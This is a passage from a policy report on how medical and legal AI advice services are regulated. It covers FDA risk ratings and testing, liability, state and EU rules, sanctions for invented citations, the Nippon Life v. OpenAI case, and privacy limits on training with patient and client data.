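The service as a whole should be rated near the severe end, even if most of its questions are harmless, because the FDA would consider where a conversation could realistically lead. A question about paracetamol can lead to one about an overdose. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer less directive. The rating may also rise because patients cannot check the advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include AI developers, objects to presuming that software for patients is riskier. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it argues that the rating should depend on whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it.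 That would favour having clinicians approve the most dangerous answers, but the rating should then reflect how many errors they catch, because a reviewer who misses two-thirds of them reduces the risk only modestly.

### Competency tests and clinical confirmation

The FDA is considering an approach loosely modelled on how doctors are tested, because nobody can test a device on every question a patient might ask. Developers would first test the device on benchmarks covering up to ten abilities in four groups: safety, clinical proficiency, generalisability and, for software that plans and acts, agentic conduct. They would have to test the finished product with its instructions and filters, not just the underlying model.

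Several of the ten abilities relate to problems that label-free training can cause. One is recognising emergencies without sending everyone to hospital. The FDA would count unnecessary referrals as failures too, which would penalise a model that had collapsed into telling all users to see a professional. Another is admitting uncertainty. False confidence in outdated information, such as the old peanut advice, would count as a safety failure. A third is answering reliably when the tester repeats or rewords a question. Majority-vote training could make a model more consistent while entrenching its errors, so a developer should not treat a good result on this test as evidence of accuracy.

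Good benchmark results might not be enough, so the paper describes five kinds of clinical confirmation, in increasing order of rigour and exposure to patients: tests on real patients' past questions, shadow running, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study, which follows patients as they use the device.

The FDA would not require a prospective study of every device. When a question has no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. The second standard would be easier to meet, and many people who ask late at night have no help as good as a median clinician. The paper does not specify sample sizes. It also does not state how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require, or how the grid relates to the FDA's three existing device classes,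 as Covington notes.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that developers would have to set the scoring rubrics and pass marks and choose the adjudicators in advance. The adjudicators, who judge whether outputs are acceptable, should be independent of the company seeking authorisation and the developer of the underlying model. According to Innolitics, the FDA would expect the same independence "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

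Innolitics read this as conditional permission to use a judge model. If the FDA adopted the principle, it would rule out any judge that supplied the training reward, and probably any judge made by the company that built the advice model. It could also affect the patient service's clinicians, who are not independent because the service pays them. Their 400 monthly labels would still help find and correct errors, but outside clinicians might have to grade the tests submitted to the FDA. The agency is also considering whether qualified third parties could maintain test sets and provide adjudicators, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For a small service, sharing a panel would probably be cheaper than recruiting one.

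### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of this monitoring.

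Innolitics strongly favour the trade. They argue that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. They have a commercial interest in easier authorisation, but their argument has some merit because a test of version 3 shows little about version 4. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. Existing guidance already lets the agency use data collected after release to settle some doubts about effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so.

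The main objection is that monitoring detects harm only after it has reached patients. The patient service's audits, for example, would need about two months to detect a rise in harmful answers from 3% to 5%. Replacing some testing before release with monitoring is therefore more defensible for advice with limited consequences, or when a new version goes to only a few users at first. It is hard to justify for emergencies such as chest pain, which a developer can test thoroughly on past cases and actors without putting anyone at risk. Predetermined change control plans could set the limits for later updates.

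### Who should answer for errors

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and many of the disagreements are about who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be accountable for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own products. This argument is strong for errors that come from training, because a clinic that rents a model usually can't see its training data or find out that the labels came from majority votes.

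The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, proposes to divide liability among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a clinic pay for claims against the vendor even if the vendor's model caused the harm. In 2025 the AMA told the federal government that it wanted to limit physicians' liability for errors made by AI. It has an obvious interest in that outcome, but it also accepts duties for its members. *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* (Texas Medical Association) describes its policy that physicians should direct the use of AI in care.

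Companies have focused on how much the FDA should require of them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for objective criteria for placing a device on the grid, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. When the FDA asked about monitoring in late 2025, device companies wanted it to use existing rules, medical groups thought manufacturers should do the reporting, and patients called for stronger reporting of problems after release, according to MedTech Dive. Patients are least able to detect an error and have the most to lose from one, so their request deserves more weight than the number of comments from each side might suggest.

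No single party can prevent every error. The developer controls the training signal and the tests, the clinic controls its local protocols and how much time reviewers get, and the clinician decides whether to approve each answer. Clinicians miss many of a model's errors, so making them solely liable would work badly. If the developer were solely liable, a clinic would have little reason to replace an outdated guideline or hire enough reviewers.

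### State laws in the United States

States regulate medical practice, and several have passed laws on health AI that apply whether or not the FDA regulates the software. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative work, but must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but requires them to disclose that they are not human and restricts the sale of users' data.

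The patient service answers questions about symptoms and medicines, but people will also tell it that they are depressed. In Illinois it would need to recognise when a conversation is turning into therapy and refer the user to a human, while still helping anyone in danger.

California requires clinics that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health to label those messages and explain how to reach a human. This rule does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have every message approved, even by a reviewer who has no time to read it properly. California also prohibits AI products from implying that they are licensed professionals. Texas requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to tell patients and to review the records the AI produces.

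Utah has gone furthest in the other direction. In January 2026, it began a pilot with the company Doctronic in which AI renews certain prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled drugs. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone. Even if all 250 were safe, up to 1.2% of renewals could still be harmful by the 3/*n* rule. That might be acceptable for a medicine that is dangerous to stop suddenly, but not for one that needs regular blood tests. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that John Whyte of the AMA argued in response to the pilot that such systems need rigorous evaluation before they enter patient care. Utah's permission does not extend to other states, so the patient service could not rely on it to renew prescriptions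 elsewhere.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act classes a medical device as high-risk if it contains or consists of AI and an outside body must assess it before sale. EU device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the patient service would probably be high-risk. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and these might include a service that decides who should go to hospital tonight.

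The deadline depends on the system's classification. After this year's postponement, the duties for systems on the Act's own list apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A developer unsure which date applies should plan for the earlier one. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would apply only through later device rules. EU device law already covers the service, and since 2 August 2026 providers have had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system.

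Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their outputs and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is not enough, since planted errors misled even physicians trained in using AI. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum catch rate, so an operator could formally comply with reviewers who miss most harmful answers. The share of errors reviewers catch when some are deliberately planted in their queue would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

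The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also uses intended purpose to decide whether software is a medical device. It considers a general language model unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but considers a model adapted for or aimed at medical use likely to be one. The patient service would therefore probably need to comply with UK device law. That law still places much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products, although the MHRA plans to move more of it into higher classes. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

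### A clinician's liability when relying on a model

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally has to show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused harm by doing so. The standard is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances. Using a model does not lower this standard. A doctor who approves a message telling a patient to double a dose can't defend the decision merely by saying that the model suggested it.

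Following accepted practice is usually legally safer for clinicians than following a model's unusual recommendation, even if the model is right. Suppose a model correctly recommends an uncommon treatment, but the doctor chooses the usual one and the patient does badly. The doctor has probably still met the standard of care. If the doctor follows an uncommon recommendation that turns out to be wrong, the patient has a much stronger claim. This encourages clinicians to use a model to confirm what they already planned to do, and may be one reason they ignore good advice. The standard could change as models improve, and failing to consult one might eventually count as negligent.

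It is less clear how courts should treat an error that most clinicians would miss, such as those Biro and colleagues planted in AI-written replies. A doctor could argue that missing such an error is normal, but courts can decide that a common practice is careless. The patient may have a stronger claim against the clinic, which is usually liable for its employees' negligence and may also be liable for its own choices. If the clinic gave reviewers 30 seconds per answer, or changed nothing after finding that they caught 35% of errors, its own records would help the patient's case. Clinics still have good reason to measure, because a clinic that never checked would look worse and more patients would come to harm.

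Reviewers in the patient service also need to know whether they are treating the patient. A clinician who approves advice for a named person is probably practising medicine, while one who grades anonymous answers a month later probably isn't. In the United States, the approving clinician generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is.

Developers face product liability as well as negligence claims. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A manufacturer whose product reaches patients through a doctor can often defend itself by showing that it warned the doctor properly, but a service that advises patients directly has no such intermediary. In the EU, a new directive makes developers liable for harm from defective software without proof of negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and courts must take into account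 a product's ability to keep learning. A developer would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that the model learned a harmful answer after release.

Discrimination can also create liability. According to the AMA, a federal rule on equal treatment in health care, as finalised in 2024, requires physicians to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. Testing models on the paired cases proposed for the probe sets, which differ only in a patient's sex or ethnicity, would provide useful evidence of such efforts.

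### Training on patients' conversations

Training without expert labels still uses patients' questions. In the United States, the main health-privacy law is HIPAA, and what it allows depends on who runs the service. The law covers most healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patients' data for them.

A clinic may use its patients' records for treatment and for its own operations, including quality improvement, without their permission. Auditing the model's answers fits that purpose well, and training a model for the clinic's own patients may fit it too. Training a model to sell to other clinics is much harder to justify. A contractor may use the data only as its contract with the clinic allows, so a vendor that wants to train on conversations needs to settle this in the contract before the service opens.

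Removing identifying details from health data can avoid most of HIPAA's limits on its use. A developer can either delete 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, exact dates and phone numbers, or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Both are difficult with free text. A mother who describes her son's rare disease and his accident at the town's only swimming pool has identified him without giving his name. Deleting dates can also damage the training data, because the right advice may depend on when the last dose was. A developer could instead shift all the dates in a conversation by the same amount, but would then need the expert's determination.

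A company that offers the patient service directly to the public, with no clinic involved, is usually outside HIPAA. It still has to keep its privacy promises, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, and Washington State requires consent for many uses of health data. In 2022 the Commission made the company formerly known as Weight Watchers destroy algorithms built with data it had collected unlawfully from children. Losing the trained model would probably harm a small service more than a fine would. Federal law gives addiction treatment records extra protection. The American Hospital Association has complained that those rules and differing state privacy laws make it harder for hospitals to develop AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

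In the EU and the UK, using health data requires a specific legal justification, such as explicit consent. People can withdraw consent, but nobody can yet reliably remove one conversation's influence from a model's weights. The service should therefore record which conversations were used to train each version of the model, keep consent to training separate from consent to use the service, and use simulated patients where they are good enough.

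### Duties of the developer, the clinic and the clinician

None of these rules appears to address label-free training directly. The closest is Article 10 of the AI Act, which will require developers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect and label training data and to look for biases in it. This would presumably cover self-generated labels. In its existing guidance on change control, the FDA asks whether errors in the reference standard coincide with the device's own, and its discussion paper would require independent adjudicators if it became policy. Both FDA documents concern how a developer tests the model, so a developer could probably still train on self-generated labels while qualified people judged the results.

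| Source of the duty | Developer | Clinic | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device law in the US, EU and UK | Obtain any authorisation or certification required, monitor the device and report serious harm | Use the device as intended; US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries | Report problems to the clinic |
| US state laws | Do not present AI as a licensed professional or offer AI therapy where a state bans it | Tell patients when AI wrote a message, where required | Review AI-assisted records and treatment plans, where required |
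| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 or August 2028 | Manage risks and training data, and design for human oversight | Appoint trained overseers with authority, monitor the system and keep its logs | Understand the system's limits and override it when necessary |
| Liability law | Answer for defects and inadequate warnings | Choose and monitor the system carefully, and answer for employees' negligence | Meet the ordinary standard of care, whatever the model recommends |
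| Privacy law | Train only on data that the law, the contract and any necessary consent allow | Establish a legal basis and set limits in the vendor's contract | Keep confidences, and enter patients' details only into approved systems |

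## Rules and professional duties for legal advice

Unlike many medical devices, legal software generally doesn't need authorisation before sale. The law instead controls who gives the advice. Lawyers answer to courts and professional regulators for whatever they send out, even if a model wrote it, and American states forbid unlicensed people to practise law. A law firm running the tenant service would therefore face strict professional duties, while a software company offering the same service with the same model might be breaking the law in some states.

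### Lawyers' duties when the model changes

Nearly every state has adopted some form of the American Bar Association (ABA) model rules of conduct, according to Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026). The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, cover the same duties and also deal with AI agents and systems offered to the public. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) notes that the guidelines don't amend the state's binding rules and are only guidance. But they show how the bar's leaders expect lawyers to apply those rules.

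The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is unusually explicit about models that change. Lawyers must reassess a system periodically, because updates can change what it does, and also when they use it for a new kind of task. The last column of the table is an inference about how these duties apply to a firm that retrains its model between two matters.

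| Duty | What it requires | What retraining adds |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understand what the tool can do and how it fails | Reassess the new version before using it on the next matter |
| Verification | Check output as closely as the tool and the task demand | Repeat any test that justified lighter checking |
| Supervision | Set policies, train staff and oversee vendors | Make a named lawyer responsible for accepting each version |
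| Confidentiality | Protect information about the client's case | Establish whether the training used client information, and whose |
| Disclosure | Explain AI use when it matters to the client's decisions | Correct any earlier explanation that is no longer true |
| Fair fees | Charge for time actually spent | Treat routine retesting as the firm's own cost |

The ABA allows some checking by sample. In its example, a lawyer who wants a model to summarise a large set of contracts first compares its summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer need not read all the remaining contracts. But a small sample without errors doesn't rule out errors in the rest, and the result applies only to the version tested, so a firm whose model learned from every correction could hardly ever rely on sampling.

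The State Bar of California requires lawyers to check all AI output for accuracy before submitting it to a court, and forbids them to let AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, give legal advice or file documents without meaningful review by a lawyer. Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that a proposed opinion in Florida would forbid agents to negotiate claims or question witnesses under oath before a trial. A committee is due to vote on the proposal this month, and final approval would probably come in the spring.

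Under Opinion 512, lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI if the client asks or if the output will influence an important decision in the case, but they don't have to disclose every use. The Florida proposal recommends telling clients whenever a client is communicating with an AI program, which would cover every conversation in the tenant service.

A lawyer who uses a model to do five hours of work in one can bill for one hour, including the time spent checking the model's draft. Under New York's guidelines, lawyers should not charge for the time AI saved or the time they spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. In California, general subscriptions are overhead. A firm can pass on the actual cost of a tool built for one client's matter if the fee agreement discloses this, but it needs the client's informed written consent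 to add a profit. A firm that retrains its model every month therefore probably has to pay for the tests itself, which gives it another reason to retrain less often.

### Sanctions for false citations

Courts usually enforce the duty to check only after something has gone wrong. Part 161, a rule in force in New York's state courts since 1 June 2026, lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to independently verify that their filings contain no invented cases, statutes or other false information (LexBlog, 2026). Individual judges can set stricter limits. Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, reports that one judge caught a lawyer using a chatbot to answer questions during a hearing and barred the practice in her court.

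The public tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters, more than half of them from 2026. Not all of these matters led to sanctions, since some courts only issue a warning. Many of the people who filed false material had no lawyer.

The best-known American sanctions case is *Mata v. Avianca*, as Vaquill AI (2026) notes. A passenger sued an airline over an injured knee, and his lawyers cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for defending the cases after the court questioned whether they existed. More recently, an Illinois appeals court sanctioned a lawyer for invented citations and quotations in a former Starbucks employee's discrimination case, according to Law360's *Ill. Atty Sanctioned For AI Slop In Starbucks Bias Suit*.

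England's leading case, *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), began with a homeless man's claim for housing. His barrister cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI, and the court concluded that she had either used it or invented the cases deliberately. A judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court later found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but referred her to her regulator instead, partly because she was very junior. It also warned that guidance alone was not enough, and that courts would in future ask what the heads of firms and barristers' chambers had done to prevent such errors. In a case heard with it, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that didn't exist.

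Invented cases are the easiest errors to prove, because anyone can search for the case and find no record of it. Sanctions give a firm a strong reason to check its court filings, but much less reason to check a private message about a deadline, because most of the tenant service's answers would never reach a judge.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A case in Chicago may help decide whether a chatbot can practise law without a licence. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes the insurer Nippon Life's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he said the release she had signed ruled this out. She uploaded his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and it agreed. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write dozens of court filings,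 including one with an invented citation.

Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026. It accuses the company of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and a declaration that OpenAI broke the law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions are responsible, as Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports. The case was still pending in October.

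Illinois has two laws that might apply. The Attorney Act, from the 1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising law. A 1917 law bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit for a company with a chatbot, but Nippon relied on the Attorney Act.

OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice. It also argues that a program that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract or aid an abuse of the courts. A tool can be useful without intending anything, though Kalish finds these positions inconsistent. Nippon responds more convincingly that it sued the company, not the program, and that OpenAI is responsible for how it trained its product. Nippon also points out that OpenAI described AI agents involved in a hacking incident as "hyperfocused" on their goal. Intent seems less important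 to the licensing claim, which depends mainly on whether what OpenAI provided counts as legal practice.

If the allegations are true, the argument that it does is fairly strong, because ChatGPT assessed Dela Torre's own situation, contradicted her lawyer and drafted documents for her case. In Kalish's view, an unlicensed friend who did the same would clearly break the law. But people have a right to represent themselves, and she decided what to file. American courts have also generally let publishers sell legal guides and blank forms, because a book doesn't advise a particular reader. A chatbot that has read someone's letters is more like the friend, because its advice is about that person's case.

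Legislators can also decide whether software counts as practising law. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that a program for preparing wills and other documents amounted to the unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature soon exempted software that clearly warns users that it is not a substitute for a lawyer.

As the National Law Review points out, the judge could resolve the abuse-of-process claim without deciding whether AI can practise law. Even if the judge finds that the Attorney Act doesn't cover chatbots, a future plaintiff could still sue under the 1917 law.

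### Wider access or stricter licensing

The case for allowing more AI advice starts with people who have no lawyer, such as the large majority of tenants in Los Angeles eviction cases. The New York State Bar Association has recommended ways for civil legal aid organisations to use AI. Melnitsky (2026), in *New Guidelines for Using AI To Aid Civil Legal Service Organizations*, reports that the association hopes to make these organisations' lawyers more productive and expand access to justice. These recommendations support using AI alongside lawyers, but many tenants can't reach legal aid at all.

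Licensing is also less fundamental to American law than it may seem. Kalish notes that Indiana's 1851 constitution let every voter practise law, and that lawyers later faced competition from companies doing legal work. Lawyers benefit from restricting competitors, so their warnings about unlicensed advice deserve some scepticism.

Some opponents of the bans also argue that they violate free speech. Upsolve, a non-profit in New York, wants to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to advise people sued over debts. A federal judge temporarily protected the programme in 2022, but an appeals court set that order aside in 2025 and told the judge to apply a test more favourable to the state.

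The case for licensing lawyers is that clients often can't recognise bad advice. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court described the state's licensing law as protecting a client from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". If Nippon's account is accurate, Dela Torre rejected correct advice because the wrong advice was more welcome. Lawyers also owe their clients confidentiality, usually carry insurance and can lose their licences.

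Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* argues that AI can also burden opponents, who have to respond to documents that look sophisticated but contain serious errors. Two studies cited by Kalish found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, but this figure doesn't measure how many of those filings were bad.

Neither side has good evidence on whether chatbots leave the public better or worse off. Banning all specialised services would probably send many tenants to a general chatbot, which nobody has tested on their local rules. If every service were allowed, some tenants would learn that theirs was bad only after losing their homes. It would be better to allow services under supervision and measure how their users fare.

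### Supervised routes to market

In England, anyone can give general legal advice. The law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people and firms. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses a language model to help people recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The firm's system is not allowed to propose case law, where false citations are a particular risk, and it must have the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

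The regulator authorised a law firm, not a model, so the approval doesn't certify any particular version of the model. But the restrictions are sensible. A tenant service could likewise start with one type of claim and leave case law to its lawyers.

In 2020 Utah opened a legal "sandbox", a programme that lets companies offer legal services the usual rules would forbid if they report data to a regulator. The regulator treats software that works without a lawyer as high-risk and checks whether customers get a wrong legal result, fail to use their rights, or buy a service they do not need. In the early years, companies reported fewer than one harm-related complaint for every thousand services. The state has since narrowed admission to favour services for people who would otherwise get no help.

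That complaint rate is encouraging but is weak evidence of accuracy. If 3% of the tenant service's 2,000 monthly answers were harmful, tenants would receive 60 harmful answers a month. At one complaint per thousand answers, the regulator would hear of only two cases. A tenant who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer may blame the court or the landlord rather than the service.

Arizona removed its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms in 2021 and had licensed more than 100 such firms by 2025. One of them belongs to Eudia, an AI company that serves large corporations. Each must have a compliance lawyer, and lawyers must still be responsible for the legal work. Arizona has relied mainly on complaints and discipline instead of the regular reporting that Utah requires, so its programme provides even less evidence about harm. A software company could use this route to own a tenants' law firm,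 but the firm would still need lawyers.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI used by courts, or on their behalf, to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. It also includes AI used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The list does not cover purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

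Tools for lawyers, tenants and landlords fall outside it too. The Act would therefore regulate a model that helps a judge decide an eviction much more strictly than one that tells the tenant how to respond, even though a wrong deadline from the tenant's model could mean that no judge hears the tenant's side. The tenant service would still have to make clear that users are talking to an AI system.

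National rules on legal services still apply. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court allowed a publisher to sell a program that assembled contracts from users' answers to fixed questions, because the program did not examine an individual's case. The provider of a language model that assesses a particular tenant's notice would find it harder to rely on that decision.

### Training on client files

A client's question to a law firm is confidential, so training a model on it raises problems even if no lawyer labels it. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers information about the client's case from any source and continues after the case ends. Training could breach this duty if an outside vendor kept the files, or if the model's answers to one client later included another client's information.

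Opinion 512 requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type. The lawyer has to explain what information the tool might expose, how others could use it against the client and what the client would gain, so a general clause in the firm's standard contract isn't enough. The State Bar of California adds that lawyers can't rely on a vendor's marketing alone and may need to read the vendor's terms or consult a security expert.

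Keeping the model inside the firm does not fully protect client information. The New York City Bar distinguishes closed systems built on a firm's own protected databases from systems that share what users enter (NY Daily Record, 2024). But a closed model trained on a landlord's files might still reveal information from them to a colleague who represents a tenant. Opinion 512 warns of this kind of leak between lawyers in the same firm.

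Privilege is a separate protection that generally lets clients refuse to show an opponent or a court their confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. Sharing those communications with outsiders can destroy it. A firm that stores files with a vendor under strict confidentiality terms can probably keep the privilege, but its position is weaker if the terms let the vendor use the files to train a model for other customers.

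Clients can also put privilege at risk by using chatbots themselves. Robert reports that the Florida proposal would have lawyers warn clients that their chatbot histories may not be privileged. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled, in *United States v. Heppner*, that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, even though he had later shared them with his lawyers. The same month, a court in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's use of ChatGPT under a different rule, which covers material prepared for litigation. A tenant can't yet be confident which approach a local court would take.

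Training on invented cases is the safest option. Lawyers may discuss hypothetical cases if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the client. A service that builds simulated tenants from closed files must meet the same standard, and removing names is not enough to meet it.

If the model needs facts about a real client, the firm can keep them in a document store that only the lawyers on that matter can open. The model can then use the documents without being trained on them, and the firm can delete them afterwards. A firm with enough material could also train a small set of additional weights on one client's files, use it only for that client and destroy it when the work ends. To train one shared model on many clients' files, the firm would need separate informed consent from each client, and refusing should not affect the help a client receives. The firm should tell clients that it may be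 unable to undo the training if they later withdraw consent.

### The tenant service run by a firm or a company

The table applies these rules to the same service in a typical American state.

| Question | Law firm | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Can it advise a tenant about a particular notice? | Yes, with lawyers licensed for each jurisdiction | Risky unless an exemption or supervised programme applies |
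| Can it help a tenant whose landlord is already a client? | Generally not | No professional rule on conflicts applies |
| Are the conversations privileged? | Probably, if tenants seek legal advice in confidence | Probably not |
| Can it train on tenants' questions? | Only with informed consent or reliable separation | Yes, within privacy law and its own promises |
| Who answers for a wrong deadline? | The firm and its lawyers, through discipline and malpractice claims | The company, if the tenant can prove negligence or deception |

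The law firm's main difficulty is the time that review takes. The State Bar of California holds lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs and advice. If the model answers tenants directly, having lawyers read only flagged answers would probably not satisfy this guidance. Reviewing every answer would take more than eight times the hours the service's budget allows. The firm could limit the model to general information and interviews, and reserve lawyers' time for advice about a particular tenant's situation. A program that calculates deadlines under rules a lawyer has verified might also reduce the work, although bar associations have not clearly accepted approving the program as a substitute for reviewing each answer.

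By contrast, nothing requires the software company to have lawyers check its answers, and hiring them to do so might not make the service lawful. Illinois's 1917 law, for example, restricts corporations that provide legal services, regardless of who does the work. A company could also worry that review by lawyers would make its product look more like legal practice. That would be a bad reason to skip review, but it shows how licensing rules can discourage a safeguard.

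The company must also be truthful about what its product can do. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. In a settlement that became final in 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. Expert grades on a sealed test set would be useful evidence for similar claims, provided the company reported the errors too.

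If a tenant files a document that the company's language model wrote, the court will usually hold the tenant responsible. LexBlog reports that New York's model rule for court papers applies to any "attorney or party" who uses AI. The company should therefore tell tenants to check every citation before filing, although few of them will know how to do this.

The company could avoid much of this risk by supplying its software to a law firm or legal aid organisation for a fixed fee. It could not take a share of the legal fees in most states, where lawyers may not split them with non-lawyers. The lawyers would decide which versions of the software to use. The contract should forbid the company from training on tenants' conversations without their informed consent.
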